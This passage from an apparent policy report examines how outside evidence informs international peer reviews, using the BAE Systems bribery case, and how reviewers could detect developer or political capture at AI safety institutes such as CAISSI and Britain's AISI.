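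A country under review through the UN Convention against Corruption controls publication and decides whether outside groups take part in the visit. Groups can still publish their own reports. The Bond Anti-Corruption Group, a coalition of British campaign groups and charities, did so for Britain's review in 2011 and 2012. It described the process as transparent and inclusive but concluded that Britain's compliance was incomplete. A less willing government could have kept the same groups out, so outside evidence may be hardest to get into the reviews that need it most.

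Examiners from the OECD's Working Group on Bribery meet non-governmental groups, academics and lawyers during country visits. The examiners can ask follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a written summary, but they decide how much of the conversation to use.

Outside groups have a weaker position at FATF. Assessors can use their work, but the procedure has no separate stage for civil society submissions. FATF's standard also treats charities as a possible channel for terrorist money, so assessors may meet them as a sector to examine rather than as critics of a supervisor.

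### How often governments take up outside recommendations

McMahon's study covers UN human rights reviews between December 2008 and May 2012. The UN's summaries for those reviews contained 6,967 recommendations from outside groups. The researchers compared 2,448 of them with the recommendations governments later made and found that 67% appeared there in some form.

| Subject of the outside recommendation | No match | General match | Specific match | Matching recommendations the host accepted |
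|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 33% | 40% | 27% | 80% |
| Disability | 22% | 61% | 17% | 94% |
| Freedom of expression | 18% | 57% | 25% | 66% |

Governments often made the recommendations vaguer. Amnesty International wanted Bahrain to allow demonstrations for election purposes, but Japan recommended only that Bahrain guarantee freedom of expression, association and peaceful assembly. The study counts this as a general match. In a specific match, Human Rights Watch wanted Kazakhstan to cap defamation awards, and the Netherlands recommended changing the law to limit them. A host can more easily claim to have followed vaguer advice.

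Hosts were also much less willing to accept recommendations on freedom of expression, which can threaten a government's power, than those on disability. Governments would probably similarly resist a recommendation to free a regulator from industry influence if they were content with that influence.

The match rates may overstate the groups' influence, because a government and a campaign group can notice the same problem independently. McMahon does not claim that the submissions caused the recommendations. Lawrence Moss, who studied 16 countries reviewed in 2008, found a similar match rate of 70% for 745 concerns. But hosts in that sample accepted only 38% of the matching recommendations, compared with 57% of the others. In the larger study, hosts accepted matching recommendations slightly more often than recommendations in general, perhaps because governments had made so many of the matching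 ones vaguer.

### The BAE Systems investigation

The BAE case shows more directly how outsiders can affect a review. BAE Systems, a British arms company, supplied aircraft to Saudi Arabia under a series of government-to-government deals called Al Yamamah. In July 2004, Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, began investigating alleged bribery in these deals. OECD examiners had visited Britain shortly before and later criticised the lack of any investigation between 2001 and 2004.

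Under Article 5 of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, the national economic interest, relations with another state and the identity of those involved must not influence investigations or prosecutions. According to the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the Attorney General's office quoted this rule to ministers in December 2005 when it asked for their views on the case. Ministers replied that the rule might not apply at an early stage, and warned that Saudi Arabia could buy its next fighter aircraft elsewhere. The Attorney General still let the investigation continue, and did so again in September 2006 after Saudi representatives warned of repercussions.

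The campaigners who later went to court alleged that Saudi officials had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism, and the British government did not deny it. On 8 December 2006 the prime minister, Tony Blair, urged the Attorney General to consider national security, but also mentioned that the case was making the aircraft negotiations difficult. The SFO dropped the investigation on 14 December. Its director had relied mainly on the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia, who also appears to have taken part in negotiating the aircraft sale. The SFO never consulted the security services directly.

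The SFO itself does not look captured. It had spent two years and £2 million on the investigation and had resisted earlier attempts by BAE and ministers to stop it. But the government was willing to leave serious allegations against a major exporter unresolved, partly for commercial reasons.

Two campaign groups, The Corner House and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, began legal action four days after the decision. In April 2008 the High Court ruled in their favour, holding that the director had to show he had done everything he reasonably could to resist the threat (New Law Journal, *Constitutional law*, 2008). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the ruling in July. It held that the director had acted within his discretion in putting the protection of British lives first (New Law Journal, *Law Reports*, 2008). Four of the five judges doubted he could responsibly have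 decided otherwise.

The campaigners lost the case, but it brought out documents that the OECD's reviewers needed. The Working Group had voiced serious concerns in January 2007, and in March it decided to examine Britain further (OECD (2007)). In June, Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007) criticised the government for withholding key information from the group, which the government had publicly admitted doing. The government later did not answer many of the examiners' 125 written questions, including some about BAE.

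In March 2007 Britain told the Working Group that other people's views on the commercial effects of the case were "of no consequence", because the SFO's director alone had made the decision. It did not mention the letters in which the Attorney General's office had quoted Article 5 to ministers and they had replied with commercial arguments. The letters became public in February 2008 through the campaigners' court case, and the examiners, from Canada and France, quoted them in their report. Without the court case, the examiners would have had much less evidence of commercial pressure.

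The Working Group adopted the report in October 2008. The examiners concluded that the government had made too little effort to find alternatives to ending the investigation or to keep commercial arguments away from prosecutors. They were not convinced that prosecutors had tested the national security claims properly, and the House of Lords' ruling did not change their minds. The group recommended that Britain consider reopening the case if circumstances changed, and that it remove the Attorney General's power to instruct the SFO's director in foreign bribery cases.

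The group was equally critical of British law. Britain had not successfully prosecuted any company for bribery in the ten years since it ratified the convention (OECD (2008)). The group warned that commercial partners and development banks might have to make extra checks on British companies if the law did not change.

### How much the review contributed to the Bribery Act

The OECD group first urged Britain to change its law in 1999 and repeated the advice several times. In 2005 the government still maintained that existing law complied with the convention. Parliament did not pass the Bribery Act until April 2010, so the group's recommendations alone had clearly not been enough.

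The review probably helped to restart the reform. In March 2007, shortly before Britain had to report its progress to the OECD group, the government sent the subject back to the Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reforms. But the Commission had first recommended reform in 1998, and it published new proposals in late 2007, almost a year before the group's critical report. That report added pressure to a reform already under way.

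Participants disagree about the main cause of the Bribery Act. Barrington (2020), in *The Bribery Act 2010*, writes that constant OECD pressure and the BAE scandal had "probably made a new law inevitable". Barrington, who helped run Transparency International's campaign for the Act, also credits a model bill that the organisation commissioned to show that a workable law was possible. The Ministry of Justice's *Bribery Act 2010* (2018) gives most of the credit to the Law Commission and does not mention BAE in its account of the Act's origins. A campaigner has reason to emphasise outside pressure and a ministry to describe an orderly process, but both accounts include the OECD group's criticism.

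The scandal also affected the content of the law. Most of the people the Law Commission consulted wanted to postpone dealing with corporate liability. After reading a business ethics report that BAE had commissioned, the Commission decided not to wait and proposed an offence of failing to prevent bribery. The OECD group had been asking for stronger corporate liability since 2005, but the Commission gave the BAE report as its reason.

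The OECD group's influence is easiest to see after Parliament passed the Act. Business groups lobbied the new government, which delayed bringing the law into force, and the justice secretary refused to meet Transparency International. Barrington credits the OECD group with leading the response. Rose (2012) argues in *The UK Bribery Act 2010 and Accompanying Guidance* that the delay showed the OECD group lacked binding enforcement procedures, although its response became increasingly threatening. The Act came into force in July 2011, and a later OECD review accepted that it met the convention's minimum standards, according to WilmerHale's *Part II*.

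The peer review was an important cause of the new law, but it depended on a public scandal and documents that outsiders had obtained. It did not reverse the decision that had provoked it, so the SFO's investigation of the Saudi deals stayed closed. The group's members also had an unusually direct interest in finding fault, because their own companies compete with British ones for contracts. Nuclear regulators reviewing a colleague abroad seldom have such an interest. Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) describes the group's members as "particularly incensed" by the BAE decision.

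### Objections to outside evidence

Campaigners want a particular result and may read the evidence accordingly. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, for example, wants to abolish the international arms trade. The day after the Working Group adopted its report, the two groups behind the court case announced that it had found Britain in breach of the convention (The Corner House's *International Watchdog Criticises Cancellation of BAE Investigation* (2008)). But the examiners had written only that new evidence had "reinforced and intensified" their serious concerns about whether the decision was consistent with the convention. They had guarded against such exaggeration by taking their facts from the court record, which consisted mainly of the government's own documents and officials' witness statements.

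Some outside groups are not independent. Governments can set up or support organisations that praise them, and McMahon mentions anecdotal evidence of this in the UN's reviews of China, Cuba and Venezuela. An industry could do the same for a friendly regulator. Under UN rules, outside information should be credible and reliable, and the human rights office chooses what to include in its summary. That gives some protection, though spot checks found the office had left out a modest number of genuine recommendations. Reviewers could also require groups to disclose who funds them.

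Lack of money also limits shadow reporting. Transparency International's British branch and The Corner House together had no more than about six employees working for a new bribery law in the early years. The later campaign cost Transparency International about £90,000, while some of Britain's largest companies lobbied for changes through their trade association. Countries with few well-funded groups get less scrutiny, and in the UN reviews outside groups directed the fewest recommendations at Asian states. A lack of complaints may therefore reflect the groups' limited resources more than the host's performance.

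People who supply evidence may also face reprisals. *Universal Periodic Review is meaningless without the safe engagement of civil society*, a statement to the UN Human Rights Council by the human rights organisation ISHR, called for ways to take part without fear of intimidation or reprisal. Reviewers can interview a source in confidence, look for documents that support the account, and publish only what the documents show. Some true accounts will then go unpublished because no document supports them.

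### Evidence that outsiders could supply about AI institutes

A shadow report on an AI safety institute could start with records requests. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so freedom of information law covers it. A group could ask for the institute's agreements with developers, lists of meetings, and correspondence about the wording of a published evaluation. Officials can refuse on commercial or national security grounds, and would often do so because of the secrecy around AI testing. A court may be able to obtain more, as one did in the BAE case.

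Outsiders also can't ask about a decision they don't know exists. The OECD examiners noted that British law did not guarantee publicity when the SFO dropped a case. The BAE decision became known partly because the investigation was already public and investors had to hear about it. If an institute quietly abandoned a test after a developer objected, former staff might be the only people able to tell outsiders about it, including who had objected and whether managers had overruled the testers. But confidentiality agreements may bind some of them. Some may also hold a grudge or work for a competing developer, so reviewers would need to check their accounts against records or other witnesses.

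Developers' own reports on new models are easier to obtain. When a report describes tests by a government institute, a group can compare that description with what the institute published. If the developer's summary is more favourable than the institute's findings and the institute never corrected it, reviewers should ask why. Developers choose what to include, so a report that omits a problem is weak evidence that the institute found none.

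Findings by outside evaluators would allow a comparison like the one in the European nuclear stress tests. Suppose independent researchers find a serious weakness in a model that an institute had examined without publicly reporting any problem. The institute may have tested an earlier version, had less time, or warned the developer privately. Reviewers with access to its files could find out which of these happened, or whether managers had kept a weakness found by staff out of the report.

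## AI safety institutes and observable signs of developer capture

Records requests and former staff are most useful to someone who knows what capture would look like at an AI safety institute. It would differ from capture at a nuclear regulator because most institutes have no safety rules to relax or penalties to withhold. But they have early access to unreleased models and can publish embarrassing findings about them. A captured institute would probably test less than it could, word its findings gently, or not publish them.

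### Three institutes in December 2026

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's research and standards agency.

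Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also dates from November 2023. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, but the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over developers. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers that break the rules.

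| | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Very few, with recent departures | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Basis of access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal duty on developers |
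| Penalties | None | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives budgets for both CAISI and AISI, with CAISI's about one-eighth the size of AISI's. Members of the US House of Representatives asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and the think tank IFP argues that CAISI could do its job well for the price of one F-35A fighter jet. Three proposals in Congress would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

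### How dependence on developers can lead to capture

Suppose testers at an institute without legal powers find a serious weakness shortly before a model's release. If they tell the developer privately, it will probably try to fix the problem. If they also publish the finding, the developer may give the institute its next model later, or allow less time for testing, without breaking any law. Without early access, the institute could do little that university researchers could not do with the public version. Managers who foresee this might soften a report even without a threat from the company. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless the company had acted to bring it about, but the public would lose the same information either way.

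Developers also have reasons to cooperate. They get free security testing by experts, and a company that openly stopped supplying models would attract suspicion and perhaps legislation. But these reasons give an institute less bargaining power if developers can have their models tested elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Testers who compete for models could be tempted to promise leniency, as the US Office of Thrift Supervision apparently did with banks.

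Institutes also depend on developers for knowledge. The developer knows how it trained the model, which safeguards will be active after release and where its own tests went badly. A small team with a few days of access has to rely on much of what the developer tells it, including its assurance that the test version is close to the one customers will get.

Recruitment is another concern, because few people outside the leading companies have worked on the most capable models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI pays less than the private sector. A tester who hopes to join a developer might avoid offending it, or might try to impress it by finding flaws that others missed. Agarwal and colleagues found that American states whose bank examiners often moved to jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter. Testers and developers may also share assumptions about which risks are serious,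 because many of them learned the work in the same companies, and this is harder for a reviewer to deal with.

### Signs a foreign reviewer could check

Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so a reviewer would need the evidence in the second column before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Evidence needed | Warning | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of access agreements | Full texts, including side letters | The developer can end access after an unwelcome finding or choose which tests to allow | An institute without legal powers took the best terms it could get |
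| Developers' rights to edit or delay reports | Agreements and correspondence about drafts | The developer can remove conclusions or hold back a report until after release | The right covers only trade secrets and time to fix a security flaw |
| Movement of staff in both directions | Employment histories, dates of job talks, records of who stepped aside | Somebody tests a model while discussing a job with its developer | Few other people have the skills, and conflicted staff step aside |
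| Financial interests | Declarations of shares, options, gifts and outside income | A tester or senior official owns part of a company whose model they judge | The person has sold the shares or takes no part in the decision |
| Share of tests published | A complete list of tests, with reasons for withholding reports | Unpublished reports are harsher on domestic companies than published ones | The reports describe weapons risks or flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
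| Severity of findings before and after developers' comments | Every dated draft and the reason for each change | Findings become milder without new evidence | The developer corrected real mistakes |
| Releases delayed or changed after a finding | Dates of tests, findings, fixes and releases | Serious findings never affect a release | The developer fixed the problem in time, or the test came after release |
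| Equal treatment of firms | Test plans, hours spent and models received from each company | One company gets fewer or easier tests | Its model is less capable or arrived late |
| Duties to promote national industry | Laws, mission statements, budget requests, managers' targets | The same managers answer for safety findings and industry growth | Promotion is a separate team's job and has no influence on tests |

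The comparison of drafts looks the most objective because a reviewer can count the changes, but the count can mislead, since developers have little reason to point out mistakes that make their models look better. Suppose that 20 severity ratings changed after developers commented, and 17 of them became milder. If honest corrections were equally likely to make a rating milder or harsher, 17 or more would become milder by chance only about 0.13% of the time. If 80% of honest corrections made ratings milder, this would happen about 41% of the time, and the count would be almost no evidence of capture.

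A reviewer would have to read each change that the testers made to a rating after a developer commented. A milder rating is justified if the developer showed that the testers had used the wrong settings and a repeat test gave a better result. A change from "serious" to "moderate" is harder to defend if it followed an email about the company's launch date. The reviewer could also check how often the testers rejected a developer's comments.

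Publication rates are also easy to misread. An institute that publishes nine of its ten reports may have withheld the most important one. Another may publish only two of ten because the other eight contain instructions useful to attackers.

### What the public record shows

Outsiders can apply only part of the table to CAISSI and AISI.

| Sign | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreements | In outline | In outline |
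| Rights to edit or delay reports | Cannot be judged from outside | Cannot be judged from outside |
| Movement of staff | Prominent cases only | Prominent cases only |
| Financial interests | Mostly cannot be judged from outside | Mostly cannot be judged from outside |
| Share of tests published | Cannot be judged from outside | Cannot be judged from outside |
| Severity before and after comments | Cannot be judged from outside | Cannot be judged from outside |
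| Releases delayed or changed | Cannot be judged reliably from outside | Cannot be judged reliably from outside |
| Equal treatment | In part | Cannot be judged from outside |
| Promotional duties | Can be judged | Can be judged |

CAISSI's promotional duties are the clearest warning sign of developer capture. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. The centre also represents American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A presentation by its chief of staff, published by NIST (2026), lists the adoption of American AI among the centre's focus areas. NIST itself exists to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness (House Science Committee, 2026).

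Unlike Japan's NISA, which sat under a ministry that promoted nuclear power, CAISI has a promotional duty itself. Its managers could reply that foreign customers will trust American models more if a competent body has tested them. Like the defence of the IAEA's mandate, this argument is more convincing over the long run than for any single report. The case for a larger budget makes it harder to accept. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) proposes raising the centre's funds from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year, and justifies the increase by the global adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance".

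The evidence on access is thinner. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, but outsiders do not know whether a developer can edit or delay a report. The wider voluntary testing framework, in which the centre plays a part, is also hard for outsiders to study because the administration has declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

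The public record on equal treatment is lopsided. Officials told the centre in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but on 17 July NIST (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reads as fair. The testers compared the model with American ones and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. They called its safeguards and security "mixed", though they thought it potentially more resistant to some attacks than other Chinese models they had tested.

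A reviewer would still ask why the weaknesses of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, are public while reports on unreleased American models stay private. One innocent reason is that anybody can download GLM-5.2, so the testers needed no confidential access. The centre has also continued to issue guidance, including a draft on evaluation methods that NIST has opened for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press's claim that the centre has "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad, although the reports that have become scarce are the ones that would reveal favouritism.

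Staff have moved both ways between developers and the institutes. Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later went to Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to head CAISI and removed him after four days. These moves don't show that anyone favoured a past or future employer. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know which models these people had worked on and when their job talks began.

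Elon Musk had a more direct conflict of interest in 2025. He owned xAI and led DOGE, the government's cost-cutting effort, which threatened the institute's future. xAI signed an agreement to work with the institute during this period, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). The institute survived, partly because Congress and much of the technology industry supported it. Staff who tested xAI's model would have known that its owner could influence whether they kept their jobs, whether or not he ever tried to.

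The industry's support for the centre is ambiguous. ABC News reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money. A company might want a competent tester because it takes the risks seriously, or because it would rather deal with a friendly centre than a regulator. The second motive resembles Olney's 1892 advice to the railways about the Interstate Commerce Commission. OpenAI's request would be more reassuring if the centre had a record of publishing findings that OpenAI disliked.

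AISI looks better on money and promotion, although it also relies on developers' goodwill. Its larger budget lets it employ more experts, which should make it less dependent on companies' explanations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, so the testers are evidently looking for faults. That count doesn't show how many serious findings stayed private or whether any developer postponed a release because of them.

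AISI's parent department also promotes the British technology industry, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their AI in public services. A minister who wants that cooperation to succeed may not welcome a harsh report on either company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would need a wider mandate. Building this industry might reduce AISI's reliance on early access to models, but it would also make the institute responsible for promoting an industry.

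### Control by politicians and capture by developers

If CAISI found a serious weakness in an American model and the report never appeared, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was political control or developer capture. A White House official might have blocked the report to avoid embarrassing the president, which would be political control. The centre's managers might have withheld it because the developer had hinted that it might stop supplying models, which would be developer capture. Or the developer might have complained to the White House, which then ordered the centre to withhold the report. In that case the centre would be under political control, but the developer would still have got its way.

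Pressure from developers and pressure from politicians need different remedies. A fixed term for CAISSI's director would protect the centre only from a minister, and a legal right to demand models would protect it only from a developer that withholds its next model. Maggetti expects agencies that rely on industry to be better at resisting politicians, but CAISSI has little protection from either, because companies control its access to models and politicians control its budget and leadership.

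Most of the public evidence about CAISI concerns politicians. Chris Fall, who became director after Burns, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. If Anthropic had captured the centre, the government would probably not have dismissed a former Anthropic researcher within days. Political hostility to the company may explain the dismissal. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had been open about his disdain for Anthropic. A centre under orders to be harsh on one company would lack independence without having been captured by the industry.

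In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal reporting line is harder to review than a formal one because it may leave no written instructions.

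Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government makes its AI decisions. Kratsios had told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The case for closeness has some merit, because a developer can put off a small office inside NIST more easily than it can refuse the president's staff. The new arrangement could therefore make the centre less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it would do so by making the centre more dependent on politicians, whom companies can also lobby.

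Axios reports that Amazon has already raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon's motives are unclear, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models. It was asking for more scrutiny of another company, whereas corrosive capture would involve pressure for less. The episode still shows that a company can bypass the testers and appeal to a senior official.

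The Commerce Department weakened its protection against both political and industry influence on 19 August 2026, when it replaced its scientific integrity policy. The earlier policy was meant to keep political motives from suppressing, delaying or altering scientific findings, and to protect them from "inappropriate influence", a phrase broad enough to include pressure from industry. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that the new policy omits this language. NPR connects the timing with a dispute over census data, and there is no sign that anyone had AI testing in mind.

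The Department of Commerce's new policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), binds CAISI. It applies to every office in the department and to everyone there who does or manages scientific work, including political appointees, and its definition of science includes "evaluation science". NIST may have its own procedures, but they must not conflict with the department's.

Staff still have some protection. The policy forbids falsification, which includes omitting results so that the research record becomes inaccurate. An official who had a model's test score changed without justification would break the rules, but one who delayed an accurate report until after the model's release might not, because the policy no longer explicitly bans delay. In units without their own procedures, complaints go to an officer who reports to the deputy secretary, chooses the five employees on any investigating committee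 and makes the final decision. The policy covers people at the department, so it would not obviously apply to a White House official who asked for the delay.

Congress could ask the department about such cases, but Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that it had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years or produced any documents (House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026)). Her complaint covers the whole department and does not name CAISI.

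To tell political control from developer capture, a foreign reviewer would need to trace individual decisions. For each report that the centre delayed, softened or dropped, the reviewer could ask who first proposed the change, whether the developer had contacted the centre or the White House beforehand, and whether officials had treated a similar finding about another company the same way. If the changes helped whichever company was in political favour at the time, political control would be the more likely explanation. If they kept favouring developers under administrations with different attitudes to the industry, that would point to capture. However, CAISI and its predecessors have existed for only three years, so there are few decisions to compare.

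## Standards of independence and conditions of membership

A reviewer who traced CAISSI's decisions would still need a written rule to judge them against. Nuclear reviewers have GSR Part 1 and banking reviewers have the Basel Core Principles, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI institutes. If a developer held a draft evaluation for six months and then asked for changes, a reviewer could call this worrying but not a breach. In some other fields, public bodies have agreed on a standard of independence and made it a condition of full membership in their international network.

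### How human rights institutions earn their status

Many countries have a public commission or ombudsman that investigates human rights abuses, often committed by the government that funds it. The UN General Assembly endorsed minimum standards for these bodies, known as the Paris Principles, in 1993. An institution needs a broad mandate in the constitution or a statute, members from different parts of society with a stable term of office, and enough money to be free of government control. It must be able to take up cases on its own initiative, and government officials may join its deliberations only as advisers.

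The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) grades institutions against these principles every five years. According to Lee's *Human Rights Commission Awarded 'A Grade' in Evaluation*, an A means full compliance and a B means partial compliance. Only institutions with an A can vote or hold office in the alliance, or speak in their own right at the UN Human Rights Council, though those with a B can attend the alliance's meetings. The alliance had 118 members, 91 with an A and 27 with a B, according to Asia Economy's *World Human Rights Organization Federation, Special Review by Human Rights Commission*.

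A sub-committee of four A-status institutions, one from each world region, examines the applications. If serious concerns arise between regular reviews, it can open a special review. It can also defer a decision, or recommend a downgrade and give the institution about a year to respond. Burundi's commission, for example, fell to B status in 2017 and regained A status in 2021, but the sub-committee recommended another downgrade in 2024.

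The reviewers are peers, so they might be lenient for the same reasons as nuclear and banking reviewers. But there are only four reviewers for 118 institutions, so a host seldom gets the chance to retaliate, and reviewers leave the room when the sub-committee considers their own institution.

### South Korea's contested A

South Korea's commission has kept its A status through 18 years of criticism. The Sub-Committee on Accreditation (2008) renewed it, but noted that the commission lacked complete autonomy because the budget law classed it as a central government institution. The sub-committee also had concerns about how the country selected commissioners, the diversity of their backgrounds, and whether they had legal immunity for their official work. South Korea had done nothing about these three concerns by March 2014, so the sub-committee deferred its decision then and again in October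 (Sub-Committee on Accreditation, 2014).

This time the law changed to give commissioners immunity, set eligibility criteria and let civil society groups recommend candidates. The Sub-Committee on Accreditation (2016) renewed the commission's A grade and commended it for advocating the changes. The commission's staff could probably use the threat to that grade when arguing with politicians who had ignored the same advice for years. An AI institute that wanted more independence from its ministry could use a grade from foreign reviewers in the same way.

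The amendments did not settle how commissioners are chosen. The president chooses four, the National Assembly four and the chief justice three, and GANHRI (2021) found that the commission's rules do not set one formal process for all three to follow.

In September 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol appointed Ahn Chang-ho to chair the commission. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December, and the National Assembly voted to lift it within hours. In February 2025, during Yoon's impeachment trial, the commission adopted a resolution urging courts and investigators to respect the suspects' right to defence. It rejected a proposal to investigate whether martial law had violated citizens' rights. A human rights commission may properly defend unpopular suspects, and Ahn has described the resolution as a call for due process, but the commission's refusal to investigate martial law is much harder to explain.

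After civil society groups raised concerns, the sub-committee decided to open a special review (Asia Pacific Forum, *Asia Pacific NHRIs reviewed at latest SCA session*). The commission responded by setting up an 11-member task force to protect its grade (Asia Economy, *Human Rights Commission Forms TF to Prevent Downgrade*). In May 2025 it decided to present the resolution to the reviewers as one of its actions on martial law (Asia Economy, *NHRCK to Include 'Guarantee of Yoon's Right of Defense'*). The threat of a downgrade at first led the commission to defend its conduct rather than change it.

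The commission repealed the resolution on 12 October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Rights watchdog scraps recommendation on Yoon's right to defense, plans apology* (2026). On 27 November it announced that the sub-committee had renewed its A rating, subject to approval by GANHRI's executive board. The reviewers again wanted the law to provide a single, independent selection process. They also advised against sharing premises with other government bodies in some circumstances, according to 박 (2026), in *간리, 한국 인권위 'A 등급' 유지…"차별금지법 제정 노력" 권고도*. On 3 December, five commissioners read out an apology for the resolution, which they said had undermined the commission's independence. The vote for the apology was six to four, with Ahn abstaining, according to Park (2026), in *Rights commission apologizes for recommendation on Yoon's right to defense*.

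The repeal came shortly before the result of the review, so the grade may have influenced it. But the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and voters had elected a president from the opposition that June. The commission protected Yoon while he was in power and condemned him once his opponents governed, so it may have recovered its independence or simply followed the change of government. An outsider cannot tell which from the grade, because it was an A before, during and after the affair.

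India's case has also gone on for many years. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026) records that the sub-committee raised concerns about India's commission in 2011 and repeated them in five later years. One concern is that police officers on loan from the government investigate complaints against the police. In March 2025 the sub-committee recommended downgrading the commission to B status. The commission challenged this and lost, but GANHRI then postponed the final review from March to November 2026. The submission supports the downgrade and calls the commission's recent improvements cosmetic, such as a redesigned website that displays many figures but no longer gives clear data on deaths in custody.

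The recommendation has been useful to domestic critics even without a final downgrade. Joshi (2026) reports in *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* that an Indian Supreme Court judge drew attention to the recommendation in a December 2026 speech condemning custodial violence.

These two cases suggest that accreditation can get a law amended but has much less effect on who appoints the decision-makers or how those decision-makers behave. FATF's reviews have a similar weakness.

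### Independence from government and from industry

The Paris Principles set out requirements for independence from government in some detail but do not mention industry. That suits bodies whose main work is to hold the state to account. Data protection authorities supervise companies as well as public bodies, so they need independence from both.

The Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide network of data protection authorities, admits an authority as a member only if it has a legal basis, suitable powers and an appropriate degree of autonomy and independence. Other bodies can attend as observers. The independence condition covers pressure from any source, but "appropriate" is so vague that an applicant could fail it only in an extreme case.

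European Union law is stricter, because it demands "complete independence". Germany argued that this meant independence from the companies under supervision, and that regional governments could therefore oversee the supervisory authorities. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2010, partly because a regional government might favour companies that were important to the local economy. The court thus recognised that a government may tolerate capture because it wants an industry to do well, and concluded that a supervisor must be independent of both government and industry. An AI institute inside a ministry that promotes AI is in much the same position as the German authorities were.

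### What the Network has agreed

The institutes' own forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has no such condition. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and were potential members, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member at that stage. A country could join without having an institute. Shortly before the first meeting, Canada and South Korea had only announced plans for theirs, and France had a testing programme but had not yet named it as its official institute.

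The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as their priorities. The commitments under all four headings include "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so it is hard to see how a member could break one. The statement sets no conditions for membership and does not mention independence.

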